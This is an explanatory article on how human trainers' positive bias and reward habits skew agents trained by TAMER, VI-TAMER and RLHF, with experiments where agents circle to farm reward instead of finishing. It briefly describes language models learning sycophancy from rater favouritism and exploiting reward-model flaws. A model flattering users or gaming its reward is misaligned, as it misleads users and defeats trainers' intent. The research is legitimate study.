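# How human trainers' emotional reluctance and reward habits skew learned behaviour

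## How people train machines by approving and disapproving

A person can train a machine by watching what it does and signalling approval or disapproval. The trainer does not need to know how to program or how to do the task, but must be able to recognise good behaviour. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, whose comments help athletes play better than the coach could. Researchers have trained software agents and robots this way since the early 2000s, and AI companies now use a version of the method on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both settings the learning method treats each signal as evidence of how good the behaviour was, although people also approve of things for other reasons.

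In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) asked people to train a simulated robot car. The car sits between two hills and must reach a marker on top of the right-hand one as fast as possible. At each moment it can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. The trainers first drove the car themselves until they knew what a fast run looked like. Then they gave up the controls and watched for up to twenty runs, pressing "p" straight after behaviour they approved of and "n" straight after behaviour they disapproved of. Knox and Stone asked them to be prompt and consistent, and warned them not to reward an action they expected before the car had taken it.

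A kind-hearted trainer in that chair might press "p" to encourage the car when it creeps to the right after a minute of rocking at the bottom. When it rolls back, she might let the mistake pass because she has already pressed "n" six times in a row. On the fifteenth run, she might press "n" for a move that earned a "p" on the third, because she now expects more. None of these choices is careless, and a human pupil would probably understand them all. The program receives only a plus or a minus, which it attaches to a situation and an action. What does it learn if the presses reflect kindness, encouragement or habit as well as the quality of the move?

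### Reward, policy and discounting

The answer depends on what the learner does with the signal. Explaining this requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces them with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number the thermostat receives after each action: 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "heater on below 70, off otherwise". The thermostat starts with a random policy and adjusts it to get more reward.

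More reward over what period, though? Reinforcement learning answers with the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. When γ is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. As γ falls towards 0, the agent becomes what *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) calls myopic, meaning that only the next reward matters.

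Suppose the room is at 65°F and the heater adds one degree per step. Turning it on gives a reward of 0 at 66°F and 67°F, then 1 at 68°F and on every later step if the policy holds the room there. With γ = 0.9, the first reward of 1 is worth 0.9² = 0.81 now, and the whole stream is worth 8.1. Leaving the heater off is worth 0. A learner with γ = 0.9 therefore has reason to heat the room, while one with γ = 0 does not, because it counts only the next reward, which is 0 either way.

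If a person beside the thermostat presses "good" as soon as the heater comes on in a cold room, the myopic learner can learn well from that signal, because the person has already considered the action's long-term value and expressed it as an immediate reward.

### Live training

In live training, a *trainer* watches an agent act and reacts to single actions or short stretches of behaviour. These reactions are *evaluative feedback*, which conveys how good or bad the behaviour was but not what to do instead.

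The best-known method of this kind is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2008) first applied to Tetris. A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback. After each button press, it compares the signal with its prediction for that state and action, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in the new state, without adding up the feedback that might follow later. If the trainer presses nothing, the predictions stay the same, because the trainer may only have stopped paying attention. To turn an ordinary reinforcement learner into a TAMER agent, Knox and Stone advise setting the discount factor γ to 0 and replacing the usual reward with the human signal. They reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the press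 can serve as a direct label on the action.

People react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, according to MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, so in fast tasks TAMER spreads the feedback from each press over the several actions that might have prompted it. Knox and Stone found that the agent tries enough new actions if it always takes the one with the best predicted feedback. Their argument assumes that the trainer is willing to press "bad" and will punish an unwanted action until its predicted feedback drops below that of some alternative, at which point the agent switches.

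Other systems interpret a trainer's button presses differently from TAMER. Some earlier systems fed the presses to a far-sighted learner as ordinary reward. This can produce positive circuits, loops of actions that earn net positive reward each time round, so the agent keeps circling and never finishes the task. COACH, the method MacGlashan and colleagues propose, treats a press as an estimate of the *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than what the learner would do on average in the same state. Each interpretation depends on a different assumption about what the trainer means, and a designer who chooses the wrong one can end up with a badly trained agent even when the feedback is sincere.

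### Preference-based fine-tuning

People can't judge every word a chatbot writes, so developers of language models collect judgments on finished outputs from people called *raters* and train a second model to stand in for them. Raters usually compare outputs because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The idea came out of work on simulated robots and video games. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. By 2019 researchers were applying the same approach to language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

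Classic RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers so that it responds to questions. They then collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores how much people would like a given response to a prompt. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

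Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how a rater's hidden opinion turns into a choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the hidden score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In words, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible.

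The last step has an objective of its own:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the responses y that the model's policy π produces. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the same responses lie. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation of human opinion. Without it, training tends to find the places where the approximation fails. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call β the *optimisation pressure*: a large β makes the penalty cheap and pushes the model hard towards high scores, and a β near 0 leaves it close to where it began. (Lambert uses the letter the other way up, for the weight of the penalty itself, so the same words about "raising β" can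 mean opposite things in two papers.)

In the terms used for the thermostat, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The response does not determine the next prompt, and the score arrives only once, at the end, so most implementations set γ to 1, which removes discounting. A chatbot trained on single exchanges therefore cannot learn to repeat a loop of actions, as a robot with a generous trainer might. If generous scoring harms the chatbot, it must do so in some other way.

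In this stage of training, developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. The leading models go through many rounds of both. Human judgment still dominates the training that shapes tone, style and the subtler preferences that nobody has written a program to check.

### Absolute signals and comparisons

A button press, a mark out of ten and a thumbs-up are *absolute* signals. Each has a meaningful size and sign on its own, whereas a comparison only ranks the options. Which human habits do harm therefore depends on the type of signal.

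If a generous trainer adds 0.7 to every reward, an action that deserves −0.5 gets +0.2, which turns disapproval into mild praise. For a far-sighted learner that sums its rewards, each extra step then adds 0.7 more to the total, whatever the step achieves. A myopic learner is less affected, because raising every reward equally doesn't change how the actions rank. But it can still get stuck repeating a bad action if untried actions start with a predicted reward of 0, since the bad action's +0.2 ranks above all of them.

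The same generosity has no effect when a rater compares two responses, because it raises both scores by 0.7 and leaves the gap between them, and so the probability of every choice, unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the fit to the data. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses answer the same one. A rater can therefore be more indulgent about hard questions without skewing the comparison, as long as the indulgence applies equally to both answers.

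Favouritism can skew comparisons between responses. Suppose a rater gives an extra point to whichever response agrees with her. Between two responses of equal merit, the one that agrees with her wins 73 per cent of the time, and the reward model will learn to score agreement as though it were quality. This is one source of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. On a fixed scale, generous marks also leave little room to reward better answers. If a rater gives a fair answer nine out of ten, an excellent one can score only one point higher.

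### Feedback as a fixed function

TAMER and the reward model both treat feedback as a fixed function of the behaviour judged. TAMER's predictor takes in a state and an action, while the reward model takes in a prompt and a response. Neither has an input for what the learner did earlier, what the person hopes it will do next, or how the person feels about it. Zhang and colleagues say TAMER implicitly assumes that feedback depends on the quality of the chosen action and is independent of the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues note that if this assumption held, and if trainers meant their signals as something to maximise, one could simply treat feedback as a reward function and use standard algorithms.

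Knox and Stone already suspected in 2009 that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves. This would make the function they wanted to learn a "moving target", so they recommended learning algorithms that could follow it.

The assumption allows for mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater comparing two responses with a reward gap of 1 picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time, and these mistakes average out over many comparisons. But a habit skews ratings in the same direction every time, and collecting more data from people who share it only entrenches it in the learner.

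Four habits of human trainers break the assumption. People give more positive than negative feedback even when performance is poor, which researchers call positive bias. They also use reward as encouragement or guidance, pressing "good" to steer the next action when the learning method treats it as a judgement of the last one. They judge an action against the learner's recent behaviour, so they can praise a mediocre move after ten bad ones and criticise the same move after ten good ones. They may also go easier on a learner that seems hurt or sad.

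## How much more often trainers reward than punish

The earliest measurement of positive bias seems to come from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), an MIT Media Lab study of how ordinary people would teach a robot. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to play Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake.

### The Sophie's Kitchen study

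Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake the cake, the robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, put the batter in a tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down, and use one object on another. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. At the start, the robot chooses more or less at random. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring an automatic reward of −1 and end the attempt.

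Players could send Sophie only feedback, not instructions. They dragged the mouse up for a green, positive message or down for a red, negative one, and the length of the drag set its value, from −1 to +1. The robot kept moving while they did this. Players trained for as long as they liked. The experimenter then tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone and paid them between $5 and $10 depending on the result. All but one player succeeded.

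On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive, or about 2.3 for every negative one. Thomaz and colleagues first assumed that this was because Sophie, the robot, improved and so earned more praise. But when they checked the first quarter of each session, long before Sophie was behaving correctly, most players were already giving more positive than negative messages. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) puts the number at 16 of the 18.

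The 69.8 per cent is a share of messages, so a faint green one counts as much as a full red one. Some green messages were also attempts to steer Sophie's next move, which makes the figure an imperfect measure of approval.

### Later measurements

Knox and Stone compared the total positive and total negative reward that each trainer gave over a session in two earlier experiments, in which 27 people had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 had trained the car between two hills. Forty-five of the 46 gave more positive reward, and the remaining one, a car trainer, gave equal amounts. The 45 include eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game. Many of those agents averaged less than one.

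Other researchers have found a weaker bias. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, had 14 people teach a robot by voice, using only the words "yes" and "no". The robot had to carry a nut to a squirrel on a grid while avoiding three bombs. The teachers thought they were talking to a program, but the robot was steered by a second participant, who could hear them but saw only an empty grid. Five of the 14 teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no". The other nine showed no significant bias, though "yes" was significantly more common in the pooled data. To get expressive voices, the researchers had asked the teachers to speak as they would to a two-year-old, which may also have made them more encouraging.

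Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" louder and with more energy than "yes". People who criticise less often may therefore criticise more forcefully, and a simple count would then overstate how generous they are. A key that always sends −1 doesn't record that extra force unless the trainer presses it several times.

The largest study found the most even split between reward and punishment. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, recruited visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train a TAMER agent on a version of Super Mario Bros. Of the keypresses they analysed, from nearly 500 people, 107,395 (52 per cent) were positive and 99,702 were negative. This total pools everyone's presses, so a few very active trainers who mostly punished could be hiding a majority who mostly rewarded. The game may also have mattered, because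 trainers could see Mario die from his mistakes and a chart above the game showed the agent's scores, which made failure hard to overlook.

Positive bias is common, then, but there is no single rate that a designer could subtract from everyone's feedback.

### Why people reward more than they punish

The learner's improvement explains some of the surplus. In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, web users trained a robot to find its way across a small grid with walls. In three of the five versions, trainers whose robots did better gave a significantly higher ratio of reward to punishment, though the generous feedback may have helped those robots learn. But improvement cannot explain the surplus in the first quarter of the Sophie sessions or with the eight bad Tetris agents, where there was little good play to reward.

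Trainers who give more positive than negative signals may be ignoring bad moves rather than praising them. A trainer who rewards three good moves and ignores seven bad ones gives only positive feedback, all of it accurate. The difference matters for a TAMER agent, which learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback.

Telling these cases apart requires an independent measure of how good each move was. Knierim and colleagues calculated one by comparing each move with ideal play, then compared it with the loudness of the feedback, counted as positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The two were significantly correlated for only three of the 14 teachers. Network delays and gaps in the records may have weakened the correlation, but the result gives little reason to treat a trainer's voice as a precise measure of how good a move was.

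Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may also have stopped punishing because it seemed to have no effect on Sophie. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates the long-term reward for each action in each state. A red message lowers the estimate for the action just taken, but the player sees no effect until the robot returns to the same state, which can take a very long time. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal point to a parallel in the same experiment. Players could attach a message to a particular object, but the program treated it like any other message. Many tried this at first but stopped when they noticed it made no difference.

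The researchers responded by making the robot react at once to negative messages. Many of Sophie's actions have an opposite, so if the robot picks up the flour and gets a red message, it can put the flour straight back down. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the paper, reports that treating negative feedback differently from positive feedback in this way can make learning more efficient and robust. This is a good reason to build such a robot, but it does not show that players had been holding back because they felt ignored. Showing that would require the share of negative messages to rise once the robot responded.

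Knox and Stone have more direct evidence that trainers adapt to the learner. In another version of the grid experiment, they randomly assigned 42 people to robots with different discount factors. All ten trainers of the fully myopic robot (γ = 0) gave mostly positive feedback. At γ = 0.7, five of eight did. At 0.99 and above, most trainers punished more than they rewarded. One person with a robot at 0.9 said that the reward key produced little response and that only the punishment key "worked". Because the assignment was random, differences in the robots' behaviour are the most likely reason for the differences in feedback.

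The same experiment is also evidence against the idea that people are positive only because punishment seems useless. Punishment acts most directly on a myopic robot, so its trainers had the least reason to think it was useless, yet they were the most positive. But their robots also performed best, which gave them more to praise.

The remaining explanations are that people wanted to motivate the learner and that they felt bad about punishing it. None of these studies can separate the two. Several of Sophie's players said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback, but someone can believe that without feeling uncomfortable about punishing. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that discomfort may also have played a part. They did not measure it, however, and either motive would produce the same surplus of green messages.

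Thomaz and Breazeal planned to give players a separate button for motivation, to find out whether they wanted one. If encouragement moved to that button and the ordinary feedback became more balanced, that would support the idea that trainers give extra rewards to motivate the learner. To test whether trainers avoid punishing because it makes them uncomfortable, researchers would have to vary how hurt the learner looks while keeping its behaviour the same. The cause matters in practice because an instruction can correct a mistaken belief about how a robot learns but may do little for a person who dislikes punishing.

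### Reading disapproval from faces and brains

If trainers withhold some of their criticism, a system could try to detect it in other ways. Li and colleagues filmed their museum visitors to see whether facial expressions could replace keypresses, which become less frequent as training goes on. They cut the video into clips running from one second before each keypress to one second after it, and trained a neural network to predict which key the person had pressed. They tested the network on people whose clips they had left out of its training data.

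The network was right 66 per cent of the time for trainers with no special instructions, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 70 per cent for trainers who were told, falsely, that the agent would also learn from their expressions. It was 73 per cent for trainers who could see how friends or relatives in the same room were scoring, and 78 per cent for those in both situations. Part of the gain came from trainers exaggerating their expressions when they believed the agent was learning from them.

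Li and colleagues also retrained agents on the recorded sessions, replacing the real keypresses with the network's predictions. In the first three groups, the agents did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, they scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when they learned from the keys the trainers actually pressed.

These results provide little evidence about disapproval that trainers don't express with a keypress, because every clip surrounds a keypress. The data exclude a trainer who winces at a mistake and presses nothing. If a trainer winces but presses "good" out of kindness, the network learns to treat that wince as approval. Any network trained to reproduce keypresses will also reproduce the generosity behind them. Expressions without a keypress are also hard to interpret because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, people smile for reasons unrelated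 to the agent.

Brain signals are harder to censor than deliberate feedback. Poole and Lee describe systems that use an electroencephalograph (EEG), a set of electrodes on the scalp, to record voltage while a person watches an agent. When the person notices a mistake, the voltage typically shows a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive peak after 200 to 500. People produce this pattern, called an *error-related potential*, involuntarily. Software filters the recording, and a classifier then checks for the pattern. In one experiment, an agent that moved away from its goal and triggered the pattern became less likely to make that move again.

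The classifiers are wrong fairly often, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), many of these systems need calibrating for each user. Poole and Lee report an average accuracy of 73 per cent in one study and 67 per cent in another. In the second study, people watched two clips of behaviour and silently chose the better one. The computer then picked a clip at random, and an error signal meant it had picked the wrong one. For most participants, agents trained this way did slightly worse than agents trained on preferences people stated openly.

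Suppose a robot makes 20 mistakes in 100 moves, and a detector is right 70 per cent of the time about good and bad moves alike. It flags 14 of the 20 mistakes but also 24 of the 80 good moves, so most of its flags are false. The robot can still learn over many repetitions, because the detector flags bad moves at more than twice the rate of good ones. But a learner can tolerate only so much error. In a simulated navigation task that Poole and Lee review, brain feedback generally helped when accuracy was above 65 per cent, and the results were worst when it was near 60. A later method that accounted for the classifier's uncertainty got useful results even between 55 and 60 per cent.

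Most of this work involves simple tasks. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) extends it to a robot arm reaching around obstacles. With the best weighting of the human signal, the arm learned consistently faster than it did from a sparse task reward.

An error signal can register only disapproval. When none is detected, the person may approve of the move, have no opinion or have stopped watching, or the detector may have missed the signal. Designers have to decide how to score these cases. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm received −0.5 or −1 for a choice that set off an error signal, depending on how serious the error was, and +1 otherwise. This rule builds a positive bias into the software, because every mistake the detector misses earns +1. The detector in the example above would reward six of the robot's 20 mistakes.

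The alternative is to treat a missing signal as no feedback. This avoids false praise, but the agent then learns only what to avoid. It has to find the right action by elimination, and it cannot distinguish an adequate move from an excellent one.

Some researchers have looked for a positive signal to fill the gap. Poole and Lee describe work by Wirth and colleagues on the P300, a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after an event. They could use it to distinguish a simulated robot moving towards its target from one reaching it. It is not clear whether this would work in other tasks. The P300 is also associated with surprise, so the signal may fade as the robot improves and the trainer comes to expect success.

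## Why generous reward can make an agent circle instead of finishing

Too much praise does the most harm to a learner that adds up its rewards over time. Suppose a robot is in a corridor, two steps from a doorway. Reaching the doorway ends the exercise, and no rewards follow. The trainer presses "good", worth +1, for every step forward. She presses "bad", worth −1, for only one backward step in five, so a backward step earns −0.2 on average.

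The robot can walk straight to the doorway, or it can step forward and back for ever. The returns are:

doorway: 1 + γ

pacing: 1 − 0.2γ + γ² − 0.2γ³ + … = (1 − 0.2γ) / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99 the doorway is worth 1.99 and pacing is worth about 40, so a robot that maximises its return will pace. Each lap adds another 0.8 before discounting, while the rewards for going to the doorway stop after two. At γ = 0.9 pacing is still worth more, at 4.3 compared with 1.9. Below about γ = 0.70 finishing is worth more, because the later laps count for too little. At γ = 1 pacing has infinite value, so no finite reward at the doorway could match it.

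Each of the trainer's rewards looks correct on its own, since every "good" went to a step towards the doorway and every "bad" to a step away from it. The mistake appears only in the total for a whole lap, which she never sees. To break the loop at γ = 0.99, she could either punish backward steps by 0.97 on average, which means catching nearly all of them, or press "good" about 40 times for the last step.

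Researchers who wrote reward functions by hand described such loops in the late 1990s, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) seems to have been the first paper to connect them with human trainers' generosity. Loops are hard to avoid, because a robot can make one by returning to an earlier position or by walking into a wall and staying in place. If most rewards are positive, the total reward around at least one of these loops will probably be positive too. Knox and Stone doubt that a trainer could prevent this without giving feedback in a very unnatural way.

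### The car and the grid

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on existing data. They used the feedback of the 19 people who had trained the car between two hills to build a fixed predictor of each person's rewards. New learners then practised for 4,000 runs on each predictor, with discount factors from 0 to 1. A run ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the marker.

At γ = 1, all 19 predictors produced the worst possible result, a car that never reached the marker. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 produced the same result. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars trained at γ = 1, and all five were circling. Lack of practice wasn't the cause, since these cars drove well early in training and their performance collapsed as they learned more about where to get reward. For every trainer, the car collected more predicted reward per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but did worse at the task.

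The human feedback was the same throughout, so the change in discount factor must have caused the change in behaviour. But the trainers gave that feedback to myopic TAMER agents, and they might have responded differently to a far-sighted car they saw circling.

The grid experiment with 42 web users, whose ratios of reward to punishment appear above, addressed that objection. Each person trained a robot frog to find water "as fast as possible" in a walled grid of 30 squares. The shortest path took 19 moves, at about 0.8 seconds a move. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Each robot used one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1) while the person was training it.

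The learning algorithm, VI-TAMER, combines TAMER's predictor with a standard planning method called value iteration. It has a map of the grid, so it knows where each move leads, but it has to learn from the trainer what each move is worth. Four things happen in parallel:

1. The trainer presses a key worth +1 or −1, and the program divides the credit among recent moves, as TAMER does.
2. The predictor updates its estimate R(s, a) of the reward the trainer gives for move a from square s. Here a move that draws no press counts as a 0.
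3. Every 20 milliseconds, value iteration sweeps through all 30 squares and revises the value of each one: V(s) ← the highest R(s, a) + γV(s′) among the available moves, where s′ is the square that the move leads to.
4. When the next move is due, the robot takes the one with the highest R(s, a) + γV(s′).

At γ = 0 the second term disappears and VI-TAMER behaves like TAMER. At higher values, reward expected further along a path also counts toward the value of the squares before it. The program makes about 40 sweeps between moves, so the robot's plan is at most a few moves behind the trainer's latest feedback. If the robot fails, the likely cause is therefore the quantity it was maximising, not poor planning.

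Performance fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but the difference at γ = 0.7 was not significant. At each discount factor, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than every robot that did. The highest ratio at which a robot still succeeded also fell as γ rose, that is, as robots gave more weight to future reward.

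Knox and Stone then searched each trainer's final reward predictor for loops with a positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83 per cent. (Their summary of the experiment gives 86.6 per cent, which does not match the count. A later paper gives 66.7 per cent, which is the share of trainers who gave more reward than punishment.) These 35 robots would have circled for ever if they had maximised the same rewards at γ = 1, but many had low discount factors, so not all of them necessarily circled during training.

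Trainers of far-sighted robots punished more, but often not enough to prevent positive loops. Half of those who punished more than they rewarded still left one somewhere in the grid. The seven who left none all gave at least 1.5 units of punishment for each unit of reward.

One crude solution is therefore to make every reward negative, so that the robot hurries to the end to avoid further penalties. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if the designer knows in advance that every possible ending is a good one. A robot penalised for every step will also hurry towards a cliff if falling ends the task. The learner would also have less information, as it does when brain signals register only disapproval. Poole and Lee expect this loss of information to matter most in complex tasks with abstract goals, though that needs testing.

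### Learning only from the next reward

A myopic learner avoids the circuit because it considers only the immediate reward, not the total for a lap. In the corridor, a robot with γ = 0 compares +1 for stepping forward with −0.2 for stepping back, and it goes forward both times.

Designers seem to have been moving towards this solution without knowing why it worked. When a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone, who were the first to remark on the pattern, found that earlier projects with human trainers had used values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, as well as TAMER's 0. One project had used 0.99, but its agent acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 per cent of an immediate one.

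Myopia makes more work for the trainer, who has to teach the robot which move is right in every square. A far-sighted robot could in principle learn the whole route from one reward at the water, because planning would carry the value back to the start. The myopic robot's reward predictor learns which moves were approved but not what they were for. If someone blocks the route, the approved move leads into an obstacle, and the robot has learned no alternative.

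### Letting the task continue

The other remedy changes what happens at the goal. In an *episodic* task, reaching the goal ends the run, and the agent doesn't credit any later reward to reaching it. Finishing is then a kind of penalty, because the agent leaves a situation where most of its actions earn praise. In a *continuing* task, the agent goes straight from the goal back to the start and keeps collecting reward, which it can credit to finishing.

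If the robot in the corridor returns to its starting point each time it reaches the doorway, walking to the doorway over and over earns +1 on every step. That is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, while pacing is still worth 40. The trainer's habits haven't changed, but finishing is now worth more than pacing at any γ between 0 and 1.

If a trainer adds the same bonus c to every reward in a continuing task, every plan gains c/(1 − γ), so the best plan stays the best. The discount factor γ must be below 1 in such tasks, since otherwise every plan with a positive average reward has infinite value. But in an episodic task, plans that last longer collect more of the bonus.

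Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this one change and 107 new trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within the limit, the best rate of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. No two groups differed significantly, apart from a marginal difference between 0.99 and 1. Generous reward was also no longer associated with failure. At discount factors up to 0.9, the robots that did better had received significantly more positive feedback, as expected when trainers praise good work. According to Knox and Stone, nobody had successfully trained such a far-sighted agent from human reward before.

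The myopic robots did about as well as the far-sighted ones, so the benefit of making a robot far-sighted was unclear. Knox and Stone gave the successful robots two tests, without further training, to find out what they had learned besides the route.

In the first test, each robot started from ten different squares off the best path, some of which it might never have visited. Robots with higher discount factors found the water more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached it within 100 moves from all ten squares. The comparison is imperfect because robots with higher discount factors may have wandered over more of the grid during training and so received more feedback there.

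The second test blocked the best path two squares short of the water, so the robot had to find a detour that its trainer had probably never thought about. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 managed it, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The success rate at γ = 0.99 was modest, but these robots had evidently learned something about where the water was, which they could not have learned from a list of approved moves. A robot like that might eventually find a better route than the one its trainer had in mind.

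### Agents that plan only near where they are

VI-TAMER can update every square 40 times per move because there are only 30 squares. This is impossible in a larger task, and most practical algorithms mostly update states close to the agent. Knox and Stone built a version with this limitation, called aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates 40-move journeys from the robot's current square and updates only the squares on those journeys. They tested it at γ = 0.99.

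Even in the continuing task, the aVI-TAMER robots did much worse. Half of the VI-TAMER robots first reached the water within about 70 moves, while the median for aVI-TAMER was 250. The limited planner also made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt this caused the difference, since even four times as many updates would have extended its search by less than one move in every direction.

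One explanation for the circling is the combination of local planning and generous reward. Every square starts with a value of 0. Because most feedback is positive, the squares around the robot soon rise above 0 while distant ones stay there. The robot favours the higher values, so it stays nearby, plans more routes there and raises those values further. Meanwhile, the trainer cannot reward moves near the water, which is the goal, because the robot never makes any, so it never gets the feedback that would lead it there.

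This fault differs from the circuit in the corridor, where pacing really did have the highest return. Here a better plan exists, but the robot has no estimate of its value. One possible fix is to start all the values high, so that unvisited squares look attractive. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), object that such a robot would try almost everything, including moves the trainer had just punished, which would make it look unresponsive and wear the trainer out. The later article is more hopeful about a milder version that starts from an estimate of the average reward, but does not test it.

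With the limited planner, making the task continue no longer gave a clear overall advantage, though it may have made the robots' performance more stable. Of the robots that managed a perfect run early on, four of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version, compared with seven of nine in the episodic version, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

Rerunning the car study as a continuing task gave similar results with another algorithm that updates locally. Making the task continuing improved performance significantly at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and by as much as 153 steps per run at 0.99. But performance still dropped as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9. The feedback came from people who had trained myopic agents, so it may also have been poorly suited to far-sighted ones.

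The last experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the earlier episodic grid, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because the robot could only stop the punishment by reaching the water. With the pit added, a constantly punished robot could stop the punishment sooner by entering the pit. Fifty-nine people trained robots with the full or the limited planner, in episodic or continuing versions, all at γ = 0.99.

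The results followed the earlier pattern but were weaker. The full planner in the continuing task again did best. It beat both the full planner in the episodic task and the limited planner in the continuing task on all three measures of success, though only four of these six differences were significant at the 5 per cent level. The limited planner still did not clearly benefit from a continuing task.

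In the episodic version, the limited planner surprisingly did better than the full one. Knox and Stone suspect that it was too weak to find the circuits with net positive reward. If generous feedback has made circling the most rewarded behaviour, a worse optimiser may do the task better. Judging a reward signal by how a weak learner behaves is therefore risky, because a stronger one may find a loop that the weak one missed.

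Knox and Stone advise using myopic learning in current applications, where agents usually have to plan locally, and treating far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research problem.

### Later work on loops

Much of the later work comes from fields where no live trainer gives the reward. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. One popular approach trains a second program, the discriminator, to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and rewards the agent for moves that pass as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common formula for this reward can never be negative. An agent can therefore collect more reward by hovering near the expert's path than by completing it.

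The paper works through a case much like the corridor. The expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while the agent can return to the first state once before finishing. Stepping back earns about 0, but the agent then collects the reward for the first step again. At γ = 0.99, the direct route earns more only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last step. A fully trained discriminator would set it at 63 per cent, so the agent would earn more by going back.

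One remedy is to learn the reward for the state after an episode ends, a reward that most programs implicitly set to 0. If the expert always finishes, the discriminator can classify having finished as expert behaviour and reward it. Knox and Stone had mentioned rewarding the agent after it reaches the goal as an option but did not test it separately. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposes rewards that can be negative as well as positive, so that the penalty for going back cancels the reward gained in the loop. The proof assumes an expert who never loops and a perfect discriminator, the equivalent of a trainer who catches every backward step.

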